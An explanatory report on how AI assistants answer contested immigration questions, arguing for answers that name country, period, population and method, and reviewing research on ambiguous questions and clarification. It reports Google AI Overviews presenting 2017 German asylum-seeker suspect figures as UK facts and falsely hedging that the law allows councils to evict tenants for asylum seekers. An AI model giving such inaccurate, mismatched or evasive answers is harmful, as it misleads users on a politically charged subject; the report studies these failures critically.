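# How AI assistants can answer contested questions about immigration: stating the country, period, population and method

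## Why a simple question about immigrants and crime has no single answer

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, either as a chatbot or as the summary that a search engine places above its results. People ask assistants politically contested questions about immigration, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than other residents, cost the public money or lower wages. Researchers get different results depending on the country, the years, the group of immigrants and the method of calculation, although each question sounds like a request for one fact. This report calls country, period, population and method the *conditions* of an answer, because the correct answer depends on them. A question that leaves one of them out is *underspecified*. An assistant can respond with a *short verdict*, which states a conclusion in one or two sentences without its conditions,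 or with a *context-specified answer*, which names the conditions under which it holds. People disagree about which serves readers better. Crime is a good place to start because a search engine has already publicly given an answer about it that left out the conditions.

### German figures in a British answer

In late 2024, people who searched Google for asylum seekers and crime in the UK could get figures for Germany in 2017. In the reply, asylum seekers made up 14.3% of people suspected of murder and other killings, 12.2% of those suspected of sexual offences, 11.4% of those suspected of theft and 9.7% of those suspected of "body injuries", which looks like a literal translation of *Körperverletzung*, the German word for bodily harm. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact traced the numbers to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office in *Misleading Google search results on UK asylum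 seeker crime rate*, published in December 2024. The wording almost certainly came from a Wikipedia page about immigration and crime in Germany.

Google showed the figures in three places: a box of related questions, a highlighted extract from the Wikipedia page, and the AI Overview, its machine-written summary. The overview went furthest, stating that asylum seekers were overrepresented in some types of crime "in the UK". It listed the German percentages, then added that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, does not collect statistics on crime by asylum seekers. That lack of data should have kept the overview from making the claim about the UK. The misleading results seemed to disappear within about a week of Full Fact contacting Google. The charity discloses that Google has funded it.

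Google could not have swapped in the right British numbers, because nobody published them, and nobody does now. The Office for National Statistics confirmed in ONS's *FOI reference* (2026) that it holds no breakdown of crime by asylum-seeker or migrant status. The Ministry of Justice has convictions by nationality on the Police National Computer, but the minister Richards (2026) told Parliament in *Convictions* that the nationality data are not robust enough for routine publication. In June 2026 the freedom-of-information regulator rejected the ministry's grounds for withholding such counts, ruling in ICO's *Ministry of Justice (MoJ)* (2026) that only numbers below five count as protected personal information. The ministry is trying to overturn that ruling, and according to Head Topics' *MoJ Refuses Foreign National Crime Data Reveal* it has since refused a request for the 2025 figures too.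 Even if the ministry lost and released everything, the tables would list people by nationality and not by asylum status, so they would not answer the question people typed into Google.

The Google answer misstated or omitted all four conditions. Its figures were for Germany and were seven years old. They covered more than asylum seekers, since the German category also includes recognised refugees and people without legal status, and they counted police suspects rather than offenders. Full Fact also saw screenshots of the same text under two different questions, "How many asylum seekers have committed crimes in the UK?" and "What percentage of UK crimes are committed by immigrants?" The first is about a number of people and the second is about the share of crimes committed by a much larger group, so the German percentages would not answer either question even for Germany.

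### Who counts as an immigrant

A *population definition* states who is in the group being studied. The group is usually the foreign-born, foreign nationals, asylum seekers, people without legal status, or immigrants' children. These groups only partly overlap. A woman who moves from Poland to Leeds and takes British citizenship is foreign-born but has both nationalities, and official data may well record her as British. Her daughter, born in Leeds, is neither foreign-born nor a foreign national, but a study of immigrants' children would count her. An asylum seeker whose claim succeeds becomes a refugee and is no longer counted as an asylum seeker.

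Official sources define migrants differently, sometimes within one publication. A briefing by the Migration Observatory, a research group at the University of Oxford, draws on a survey that defines migrants by birth abroad and on tax records that define them by nationality when they applied for a National Insurance number. The choice of definition can change how millions of people are classified. The British politician Neil O'Brien points out on his blog (O'Brien, in *See no evil*) that in 2021 England and Wales had 4.3 million residents who were born abroad and held British passports. Data sorted by nationality count them all as British. O'Brien concludes that the data understate the long-run impact of migration. They do undercount offences by people born abroad, but the effect on the *rate* depends on how often naturalised citizens offend, which nationality data cannot show.

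In Germany, a single police database produces two different figures. According to the Federal Criminal Police Office's annual report *Kriminalität im Kontext von Zuwanderung* (2025), 35.4% of all suspects in 2024 were non-German, and 8.8% belonged to the narrower asylum-related category. Both figures exclude breaches of immigration law, which Germans can rarely commit. Either figure could be a correct answer to someone who asks what share of suspects in Germany are immigrants.

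The narrower category has also changed over time. Until 2016 it left out people whose asylum claims had succeeded, because the police recorded them under "other lawful residence". From 2017 it included them, except in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which still did not record them separately. The interior ministry's *PKS 2017* therefore warns that the 2016 and 2017 counts are only partly comparable. The category's share of suspects barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.5%, so a reader who saw only those percentages would not know that the definition had changed.

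### Suspects, convictions and prisoners

Crime statistics count people at different stages of the justice system. In the German figures, a *suspect* is someone the police have identified by the time they hand the case to prosecutors. No court has ruled on the case yet, and the suspect count excludes cases in which the police identified nobody. The figures record offences in the year the police finished their work, and 29.3% of the offences in the 2024 report took place in 2023 or earlier.

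A *conviction* is a court's finding of guilt. British figures often also include cautions, which are formal police warnings to people who admit an offence. *Prisoners* are the people in prison on a given day, including some who have not been convicted of anything. Their number depends on sentence lengths and early releases as well as on who offends. Ben Brindle of the Migration Observatory, quoted by LBC, says that foreign nationals are significantly over-represented among people held before trial because courts grant them bail less often, seeing them as more likely to abscond. But an early-removal scheme reduces the number of foreign prisoners by sending some out of the country before their sentences end.

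In the UK, non-citizens make up similar shares of overall convictions and of the prison population. *How do conviction rates and prison populations differ* (Brindle and Sumption, 2025) puts them at around 13% of cautions and convictions in England and Wales in 2024 and at 12.4% of prisoners in June 2025. But the two measures can diverge for particular offences. For sexual offences, non-citizens are over-represented among people cautioned or convicted but under-represented among prisoners. An assistant could accurately report either finding alone, and its reader would get the opposite impression depending on which it chose.

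### Why a share needs a denominator

All the percentages so far are *shares*, meaning the fraction of people suspected, convicted or imprisoned who belong to the group. A share cannot show whether the group offends more than other people unless we also know the group's size. A group that makes up 12% of prisoners is overrepresented if it makes up 2% of residents, but underrepresented if it makes up 30%. People usually want a *rate*, which is the number of events divided by a denominator, the number of people who could have been involved in them.

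If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and a share *s* of suspects, its suspect rate divided by the rate for the whole population is *s*/*p*. Full Fact gives the figures needed to calculate this ratio for two cases.

| | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 | 2012–2016 |
| Population | Asylum seekers, recognised refugees, people without legal status and some others | People from outside the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours) |
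| Event counted | Being a police suspect, immigration offences excluded | Conviction or caution |
| Share of events | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Share of population | About 2% of all residents | 4.3% of people aged 16 or over |
| Ratio | 8.5 / 2 ≈ 4.3 | 4.7 / 4.3 ≈ 1.1 |

Strictly, a *rate ratio* divides one group's rate by another's. Here the other group is everyone else, so the formula becomes *s*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *s*), which gives about 4.6 for Germany and still 1.1 for the UK. The correction is small because both groups are small.

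It is tempting to read the bottom row as a comparison: immigrants in Germany are four times as likely to offend as the average resident, and immigrants in Britain are about average. Nothing in the table supports that. The country differs, but so do the population and the measure. The British group contains American bankers and Indian nurses along with people from the countries that asylum seekers come from. The British count requires an admission or a court's verdict where the German one requires a police file. The years differ as well, and so does the base, since one column divides by all residents and the other leaves out children. Any of these could account for part of the gap between 4.3 and 1.1, and there is no way to tell from these figures how much belongs to each. (Neither ratio adjusts for age and sex, which matters a good deal for crime.)

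The ratio of 4.3 is also less reliable than it looks. The German police have said for years that they cannot calculate a rate for this group. The 2016 edition of *Kriminalität im Kontext von Zuwanderung* says that no reference population exists for it. The edition for 2024 repeats the point and adds that the number of refugees in the country is the best approximation available but cannot serve as a base. Someone who entered the country without registering can be counted among the suspects but not among the refugees, which pushes the ratio up.

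Despite that warning, the refugee counts show how much the denominator matters. Germany had 1.57 million refugees at the end of 2017 and 3.06 million at the end of 2024, or 1.9% and 3.7% of a population of roughly 83 million. The group's share of suspects hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.8%, so the rough ratio of its share of suspects to its share of the population fell from about 4.5 to about 2.4. An assistant that quoted only the share of suspects would miss that fall. Much of the growth in refugees came from Ukrainians, who were over a third of all refugees by 2024 but a far smaller share of the group's suspects.

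The Migration Observatory's *Top Ten Problems in the Evidence Base for Public Debate* (2025) lists the lack of reliable population figures by nationality and immigration status among the main gaps in UK data. This gap can make crime and imprisonment rates for small groups unusable. Brindle and Sumption note that the 2021 census found 2,130 holders of Somali passports in England and Wales, plus 6,200 Somali-born people with no passport, many of them presumably Somali citizens. If 100 Somalis were in prison (an invented number), the rate would be about 470 per 10,000 counting only the passport holders and 120 counting both groups. Press reports in 2025 that "Channel migrants" were 24 times as likely as British citizens to go to prison had a similar weakness. Full Fact's *Are ‘Channel migrants’ 24 times more likely to go to prison* explains that the underlying estimate divided prisoners in 2025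 by a population from 2021, and used foreign nationals in general to stand in for people who had arrived by small boat.

All of this concerns *empirical findings*, which are claims about what is or was true that data can support or refute. A *policy conclusion* is a claim about what a government should do. It requires a value judgement as well as findings, so even a perfectly accurate ratio would not settle how many asylum seekers a country should admit.

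### Where a condition gets lost

An assistant can answer a question in two ways. It can answer from training, using patterns its language model learned from a large amount of text, without looking anything up. The answer may then include a percentage that often appears near the words "asylum seekers" but leave out the country or year it refers to, and the reader gets no page to check it against. Or the assistant can run a search, pick out passages and write its answer from them. By Google's own account, its AI overviews work the second way. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that Google told the charity that search results back up the overviews.

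With retrieval, one can at least guess where the context was lost. In the asylum case, the trouble probably began with the search. No page with the British figures existed, so the closest match was a page on the right subject but the wrong country. The extract that Google displayed began "The statistics show that the asylum-group is highly overrepresented" and mentioned neither Germany nor 2017. Presumably the title and surrounding text of the Wikipedia page supplied both, and a reader of the whole page would not have been misled. The AI Overview then filled the gap with the country named in the search, which turned an omission into a false statement. Google's spokesperson conceded to Full Fact in general terms that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Facebook users made the error harder to check by posting screenshots, in which nobody can click through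 to the source.

Sometimes a condition such as the country is already wrong in the source, so reading the source more carefully would not help. Full Fact found an AI overview that repeated a false caption describing a video as asylum seekers arriving in Dover. The footage appears to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, India.

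## The case for answers that state their conditions

Google's overview about asylum seekers named a country, the UK, so telling assistants to mention a country would not have prevented the error. The strongest form of the proposal requires every condition an assistant states to match the data behind the number and to appear in the same sentence as the number. Under that standard, the overview would have had to begin with Germany in 2017, and anyone asking about the UK would have noticed the mismatch. A screenshot of the sentence would also keep the condition, but would lose a link to the source.

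A full context-specified answer has five parts. It opens with a direct answer for a named country and period. It then states whom the figures count and how researchers measured the outcome, gives a range where the figures are uncertain, and puts any remark about policy on a separate line. Each part is meant to prevent a particular mistake, and some of these mistakes have appeared in good newspapers.

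### What each part prevents

The direct answer comes first because caveats alone don't answer the question. Someone who asks whether immigrants commit more crime and gets four paragraphs on definitions learns only that the subject is complicated, which they probably knew already. Naming the country and period then keeps readers from applying a figure to a place or year where it is false. The German ratio fell so far between 2017 and 2024 that an undated answer could be wrong by nearly a factor of two, even if the figure was copied correctly.

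Stating whom each figure counts prevents a subtler error, which is to compare figures for groups that are defined differently. An early version of a 2025 Guardian article about foreign prisoners in England and Wales compared the share of prisoners who were foreign nationals with the share of residents who were foreign-born. Both figures may well have been right, but the foreign-born residents included naturalised citizens and the foreign prisoners did not, so the comparison made immigrants look less likely to be in prison than they are. A later version used foreign nationals for both figures. They made up 12.4% of prisoners in June 2025 and about 12% of the population the year before.

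After that fix, the article still opened by stating that foreign nationals were underrepresented among prisoners, although 12.4% is more than 12%. The claim holds only in a comparison with British citizens of similar age, and the Guardian eventually added those words to the opening sentence. Non-citizens in Britain are younger on average than citizens, and young adults commit more crime, so adjusting for age lowers the non-citizens' relative rate. Stating the method keeps readers from mistaking an adjusted comparison for a raw one, or the reverse. Someone planning prison places needs the raw share, while someone who wonders whether a foreign neighbour is likelier to offend than a British one of the same age needs the adjusted figure.

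According to the Migration Observatory's *Migrant convictions and prison population*, the 12% figure comes from the 2024 Annual Population Survey, covers people aged 16 or over and may be too low. Recent arrivals answer the survey less often, and unusually many people had recently arrived. Interviewers also skip asylum hotels, student halls and prisons. With the rate-ratio formula given earlier, a population share of 12% puts non-citizens' imprisonment rate at about 1.04 times that of citizens. If the true share were 14% (an invented figure), the ratio would be about 0.87. The data therefore support "about the same, possibly somewhat lower", but neither "slightly overrepresented" nor "slightly underrepresented". The range leans lower because the known faults all tend to understate the non-citizen share of the population, and a reader can see that only if the answer names the source of the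 uncertainty along with the range.

The separate line on policy is there because accurate figures can read like a recommendation. Bell and Machin (2013), in *Immigration and Crime*, observed that property crime in England and Wales had fallen continuously since 2002 while the foreign-born population grew, and added that there was no evidence that migration had caused the fall. Without that caveat, the sentence becomes an argument for more immigration, even though its figures are accurate. Madeleine Sumption, who directs the Migration Observatory, also separated facts from policy in an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, arguing that decent data would let people debate whether there is a problem and, if so, what to do about it.

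### Which conditions to name

An answer that listed every condition would be too long to be useful. The German suspect figures alone depend on when the police closed the file, which offences the figures exclude and how one state recorded refugees before a certain year. A workable rule is to name a condition only if a plausible change in it would alter the rough size of the answer or its direction, such as whether immigrants come out above or below everyone else in a crime comparison.

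The assistant names a condition if changing it would move the rate ratio from clearly above 1 to clearly below it, or the reverse. It also names the condition if the change would raise or lower the ratio by a factor of at least 1.5. That threshold is a judgement call, and a developer could defend 1.3 or 2. The same test works for shares and other figures, with whatever value means "no difference" in place of 1.

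An old Migration Observatory briefing on crime gives the starkest example. A 1% increase in asylum seekers' share of the local population was associated with a 1.1% rise in property crime. The same increase in the share born in the A8 countries, the eight central and eastern European states that joined the EU in 2004, was associated with a 0.4% fall. Even careful writers can omit conditions, since these sentences, read on their own, don't make clear whether "1%" means one percent or one percentage point, a very large difference when the share is small. The table applies the rule to this example and to figures already given.

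| Question | Condition changed | Answer before | Answer after | Name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suspects in Germany, 2024 | All non-Germans → asylum-related group | 35.4% | 8.8% | Yes |
| The German asylum-related group's share of suspects divided by its share of population | 2017 → 2024 | About 4.5 | About 2.4 | Yes |
| Non-citizens' share, all offences, England and Wales | Convictions and cautions → prisoners | About 13% | 12.4% | No |
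| Non-citizens' share, sexual offences, England and Wales | Convictions and cautions → prisoners | 15% | 10% | Yes, since they are about 12% of the population |
| Change in property crime when a group's local share rises by 1%, UK | Asylum seekers → people born in A8 countries | Up 1.1% | Down 0.4% | Yes |

The choice between counting convictions and counting prisoners matters for sexual offences but not for offences overall, so a developer cannot write one fixed list of conditions for "crime". The assistant has to apply the rule to each question. The rule also needs the word "clearly", because survey error alone can move the imprisonment ratio from 1.04 to 0.87. That technically reverses the comparison, but the assistant should respond by giving a range and saying "about the same".

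"Plausible" is harder to define. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models can recognise ambiguous questions, and one of its examples is "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" Canada and Australia have dollars too, but the American reading is likelier, and it would be silly to answer for every country's currency. Someone who types "immigrants" could easily mean the foreign-born, foreign nationals or asylum seekers, so it makes sense to answer for more than one of these populations.

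Nahum and colleagues also call a question *latently ambiguous* when its different readings lead to the same answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same one whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Under the rule, the assistant would leave that distinction out. They object, fairly, that the distinction can matter later, if a follow-up question depends on which reading the person meant. The assistant can usually raise it then, but has to keep track of which reading it used.

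A more serious difficulty is that the rule works only if the assistant has access to the answer under the changed condition. When a model has information about only one reading of a question, it may give the same answer for every reading, as Nahum and colleagues point out, which hides the ambiguity. Something close to this happened at Google. A system with German figures but no British ones could compare the two countries, produce the German percentages both times and so treat the country as irrelevant. The comparison therefore has to use sources rather than the model's guesses, and if the assistant cannot find a figure for the changed condition, it should still name the condition.

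### Who already answers this way

Official statisticians have long stated the conditions on their figures, partly because people complain when they don't. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office publishes its suspect counts alongside a list of what they exclude, and explains why it will not calculate a rate for the asylum-related group. In 2025 someone asked the ONS for five years of recorded crime broken down by the alleged offender's nationality, with charges and convictions where possible. The ONS replied that it did not hold the data and named the two sources it publishes from: the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews people about crimes they have experienced, and police recorded crime. That is about as good as a reply can be when no answer is available, because the person who asked learns what kind of data does exist.

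The Migration Observatory routinely states which definition of "migrant" it is using. Its *Who Counts as a Migrant?* notes that UK law does not define the term, and its briefings set out the definition in use in a section called "Understanding the Evidence". In the old crime briefing, a migrant was "usually" anyone born outside the UK. The "usually" was necessary because one of the key points concerned foreign *nationals*, who were less likely than British nationals to report being victims of crime. Applying the general definition to that finding would have misled readers. The Migration Observatory avoided this by naming the group again next to the finding, and an assistant should do the same.

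Fact-checkers often have to answer without the exact figure. Sylhet Mirror's *Are asylum seekers really more likely to commit violent crime* first states that there is no official way to compare asylum seekers' offending with that of the wider population. It uses data on foreign nationals instead, and warns that this category mixes asylum seekers with students, care workers and long-settled residents. After that warning, it reports that foreign nationals are convicted or imprisoned at roughly the same rate as British nationals, and then adjusts for age and sex. The proposal would present the finding sooner, but this order makes it hard to mistake the finding for one about asylum seekers.

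All this shows that the format is feasible and that people who work with these figures professionally think the conditions are worth stating. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because people who open a briefing have chosen to read one, unlike someone who types a short query into a search box.

### OpenAI's test-score example

At least one AI developer has endorsed something close to an answer that states its conditions for a sensitive comparison between groups. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In an example from the October 2025 version, a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, break down by ethnicity and by parents' education. The approved reply cites the annual report of the College Board, which runs the test, and gives the year (2024) and the population (high school seniors). It then lists average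 scores, including 1228 for Asian students, 1083 for white students and 903 for students whose parents have no high school diploma. It ends by attributing the differences to a mixture of factors, including socioeconomic status and access to good schooling. OpenAI's example of a bad reply is a refusal to answer, which it labels "Unwilling to discuss facts".

The example suits the proposal because an assistant could easily have dodged the question. It is an easier case than immigration, because the user has already named the groups and the measure, and one organisation holds the complete data. The weakest part is the note that many factors play a role. It gives no source and doesn't say how large the effects are, so readers can't check it as they can the 1083 figure. In an answer about crime, a measured adjustment would be better, such as the rate among people of the same age.

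Other examples in the same document support individual parts of the design. If a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the model should answer "about 100" and then give its assumptions. OpenAI counts the same number without the assumptions as a violation. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects 127. The document also has a default rule, similar to the one for choosing conditions, that a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

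One sample shows how easily people can miss a condition even when they are thinking about conditions. OpenAI approves a figure of roughly 6.97 million for Paraguay's population, derived from United Nations data for January 2025, and rejects the 2022 census figure of 6.11 million as probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and no country in Paraguay's situation grows that much in two or three years. Most of the gap must come from a difference in method that OpenAI's explanation leaves out, since one number is a census count and the other an estimate.

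OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept the expectation of objectivity, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In one new example, a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. On his reading, the model should cover all the interpretations of an ambiguous request if it can. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as described, so the document is better evidence of what one developer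 wants than of what readers get.

### Tests on ambiguous questions

In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, to test whether stating conditions makes answers more accurate. It contains 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 Wikipedia passages and a list of entries. Each entry gives a condition, the correct answer under that condition, and a citation of the supporting passages. The team started from an existing collection and used the language model GPT-4o to screen out questions whose readings made no meaningful difference to the answer, a test similar to the rule above. GPT-4o then drafted the entries, and human annotators corrected them.

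Their example is the question "Who was the king of England in 1688?" The answers listed would be James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. Whether William belongs on the list also depends on the calendar, a condition they may not have had in mind. He accepted the crown in February 1689 by modern reckoning, but the English year then began on 25 March, so contemporaries still called it 1688.

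Li and colleagues had models answer in three ways. In the baseline, a model read the passages and answered directly. In the main experiment, it first identified the conditions and then answered under each. In the third, the researchers supplied the correct conditions. The main metric was an Answer Score from 0 to 1, which another language model assigned by comparing the answers with reference answers. The main result was a gain of 20% when models identified the conditions first and a further 5% when they received them.

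Those percentages do not quite match the scores of individual models. Qwen2.5 went from 0.13 to 0.30 and then to 0.39, Gemma2 from 0.13 to 0.31 to 0.37, and GLM4 from 0.15 to 0.29 to 0.35. On a 100-point scale, identifying conditions added 14 to 18 points, and having them supplied added another 6 to 9. The proportional gains are much larger, since the scores roughly doubled in the first step, but the scores remained low.

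Part of the improvement probably comes from the scoring method. The reference contains several answers, one for each condition, so a model that gives a good answer for only one condition loses marks for the others. But models that worked out their own conditions cited the right passages no more often than models that answered directly, with scores below 0.1 either way. Citation scores rose, to about 0.2 for most models, only when the researchers supplied the conditions. Google's error seems to have been choosing the wrong passage, and this evidence suggests that telling a model to think about conditions would not have fixed it.

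Answers can also state too many conditions. Li and colleagues fault one model's reply to "Who wrote Hamlet?" for leaving out alternative theories of authorship. Hardly anyone who asks that question wants those theories, and an assistant trained on such grading would attach conditions to everything.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to sort 3,824 questions from four widely used benchmarks into fully specified and underspecified. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. These shares are rough, because the sorting model matched existing labels on only 71% of questions in one check and 77% in another. Still, both models they tested did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in every benchmark.

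One model then rewrote the underspecified questions to include the missing details, and another model answered the new versions. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer, so a score of 57.3 does not mean that 57.3% of answers were correct.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original question | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original question | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
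|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

The gains are large, and Huang and colleagues are careful to call them an upper bound, because the rewriting model saw the correct answers. The question in their title shows how much that can help. The answer key has Manchester City, while GPT-4o said Leicester City. But "the Championship" is the name of English football's second division, and Manchester City had long played in the division above it, so Leicester was arguably the better reply. A rewriter that knows the key can reword the question until Manchester City fits. An assistant talking to a real person has no answer key. It must guess what the person meant, ask, or state which reading it chose. (The researchers did check whether the rewritten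 questions simply gave away the answers' wording. The overlap rose but stayed small.)

The study is good evidence that models often contain more information than their replies to vague questions show, and that specifying the conditions helps them use it. It provides less evidence on whether readers benefit from seeing those conditions, because nobody in the experiment read the answers.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to immigration statistics. Li and colleagues mostly used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind current systems. Current systems probably fill in missing conditions more often without help, which would shrink the gain. But immigration questions are harder than trivia in ways that neither benchmark captures. Once a trivia question is fully specified, its answer is usually on a Wikipedia page. Even a fully specified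 version of "What share of convictions in England and Wales in 2024 were of asylum seekers?" may have no published answer. Where numbers do exist, the assistant may have to choose a denominator or an age adjustment, and two competent analysts could choose differently.

The newer experiments by Nahum and colleagues are slightly closer to statistical questions, because one of their three test sets consists of ambiguous questions that a model must turn into database queries. They measured only whether a method can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Their best approach averaged 63.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, against 60.9 for methods that compare answers. These scores are too low for an assistant to rely on such methods to detect ambiguity in questions about immigrants, but it doesn't need to, because its developer already knows that country, period, population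 and method tend to matter on this subject and can have the assistant check those four every time.

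## The case for a short verdict, a question back or an assumed country

A developer who doubts that readers want to hear about conditions can have the assistant give a short verdict, ask which country or group the user means, or assume the most likely context and say so. Each design works better than a full list of conditions on some questions. The best example for the short verdict comes from British housing.

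### When the answer is simply no

People in local Facebook groups have spread a rumour that councils evict their tenants to make room for asylum seekers. When asked about this in mid-2025, Google's AI Overview called it a "complex issue with legal and ethical considerations" and added that "the law allows for this in certain situations". The law does not allow it, according to *Is Google's AI even more dangerous than Musk's?*, an article in the British political weekly The New World that took the example from the housing-law blog Nearly Legal. In England, a council can evict a secure tenant only on grounds listed in law, such as unpaid rent, and needing the home for an asylum seeker isn't one of them.

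Someone who checked the rumour would have come away thinking it had some truth to it. "No, that would be illegal" is shorter, true and more useful. It is also easy to refute if it turns out to be wrong, whereas nobody can refute "complex issue". Hedging like this probably depends more on the topic than on the evidence. The question was about what the law permits, and the assistant seems to have added ethical considerations because the question mentioned asylum seekers.

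In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to give a straightforward answer, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should reply "Yes, of course they should!" The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation begins by calling this a complex question, much as Google's overview did. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This older example has the same fault, because it doesn't show a model how to work out whether a valid opposing answer exists, which is the difficult part.

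For the council question, the short verdict and the context-specified answer would be almost identical. The user has already specified the tenants, and the word "council" more or less identifies the country. No plausible change in the remaining conditions would turn the no into a yes, so under the rule given earlier the assistant has nothing to add. The answer would be different for private tenants, but the user didn't ask about them. For decades, private landlords in England could evict tenants without giving a reason, so they could legally do it to let the house to an asylum-housing contractor.

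Google's overview mentioned "certain situations" but named none. A good check on any "it depends" is to ask what it depends on and what the answer would be in each case. Google's system could have answered those questions only by inventing a law. So the example is evidence against vague hedging, but not against stating conditions unless assistants can't tell the two apart. They may well struggle to do so, because a model trained to look for conditions can find them where no reader wants any. The grading in CondAmbigQA, for example, required rival theories about who wrote *Hamlet*.

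A short verdict can also fail. Google's statement about asylum seekers and crime was plain and confident, but it rested on German data. A short verdict works when the question has one answer, so the assistant has to establish that there is one before leaving out the conditions.

### Asking which country or group

A librarian who didn't know which country a visitor had in mind would ask. An assistant that does the same can give a short answer to a specific question without guessing what most people mean. But asking interrupts the user, and it is hard to know when that is worthwhile.

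Early research mostly tried to identify the possible readings of a question. For the benchmark AmbigQA (2020), Sewon Min and colleagues took questions that people had typed into Google and had annotators write a more specific question, with its answer, for each plausible reading. Over half of the questions were ambiguous. SituatedQA, which Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi released in 2021, found that the answers to roughly one in six questions from the same source depended on when or where someone asked them, and that models did poorly on less common locations. AmbigQA required the system to list the readings itself and SituatedQA supplied the context with the question, so the system did not ask the user anything in either benchmark.

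*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later systems that had to decide whether to ask. CLAM first classifies a question as ambiguous or clear and requests clarification only if it is ambiguous. Intent-Sim simulates what different users might mean and requests clarification if those meanings vary enough. Another approach simulates the later turns of a conversation and uses them to train the model on when to ask. Detecting ambiguity doesn't seem to be enough, though. One study in the review found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but in ordinary use answer it anyway.

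In an October 2026 study, Tang and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on what the model knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means. A model that knows only one should give it, since it has no choice to offer, and a model that knows neither should say that it can't answer.

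The method tests a model's knowledge by having it list all plausible answers to a question several times. For each candidate answer, the model writes a more specific question that the candidate would answer, then answers that new question from scratch several times. The candidate stays on the list only if the model reliably returns to it. If "Scarlett Johansson" leads to a question about the 2016 film, and that question leads back to "Scarlett Johansson", the model's knowledge probably covers that reading of the original question.

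This procedure chose best among answering, asking and abstaining in most of the settings tested. Describing the decision rule in a model's instructions brought little consistent improvement. Recovering the complete list of possibilities remains hard. For 19.9% of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.5 found exactly the set of answers it was able to give, compared with 16.8% when it just listed the possibilities once. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the low score to errors in AmbigQA's annotations.

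For immigration statistics, Tang and colleagues' rule is only partly right. It is pointless for an assistant to ask "Do you mean asylum seekers or foreign nationals?" about crime in England if it can only reply to "asylum seekers" that nobody publishes the figures. But if a system has found only German figures, the rule would have it answer without asking, so a British reader can end up with German percentages. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't count readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A system with only German figures should at least name Germany in its reply.

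### What needless questions cost

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when models do ask questions. Their simulated user has a fixed list of preferences that together identify one reading of the request. If the model answers under the wrong reading, the simulated user corrects it. If the model asks a relevant question, the simulated user gives the matching preference, and it answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". A conversation can last up to ten turns.

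The study counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA under four ways of deciding when to ask. The first three columns of figures are averages per conversation, and a "clean" conversation has none of these problems.

| How the model decides | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Average length | Clean conversations | Final accuracy |
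|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% | 59.8% |
| Intent-Sim | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 29.6% | 62.0% |
| Instructions tuned on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% | 64.7% |

The model guesses unless it is told to ask questions. When told to ask, it makes about a third as many wrong assumptions, but the conversation more than doubles in length and most of the extra questions are useless. The weighting makes this result look better than it is, because an irrelevant question early in a conversation counts as less than one question. Some models kept asking about finer and finer variants of a point the user had already settled. Others correctly worked out what the user meant but still asked for confirmation.

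The tuned instructions did best, though not by much. Dutta and colleagues wrote them by having an AI coding tool review 600 earlier conversations for recurring mistakes. Those conversations came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. It also isn't clear which kind of task immigration questions resemble. In a set of chart-drawing tasks, where the data table limits what can be unclear, always asking raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. Four known conditions (country, period, population and method) limit an immigration question in a similar way. But in a set of database queries, which also come with tables, always asking cut the clean share from 36.0% to 17.4%.

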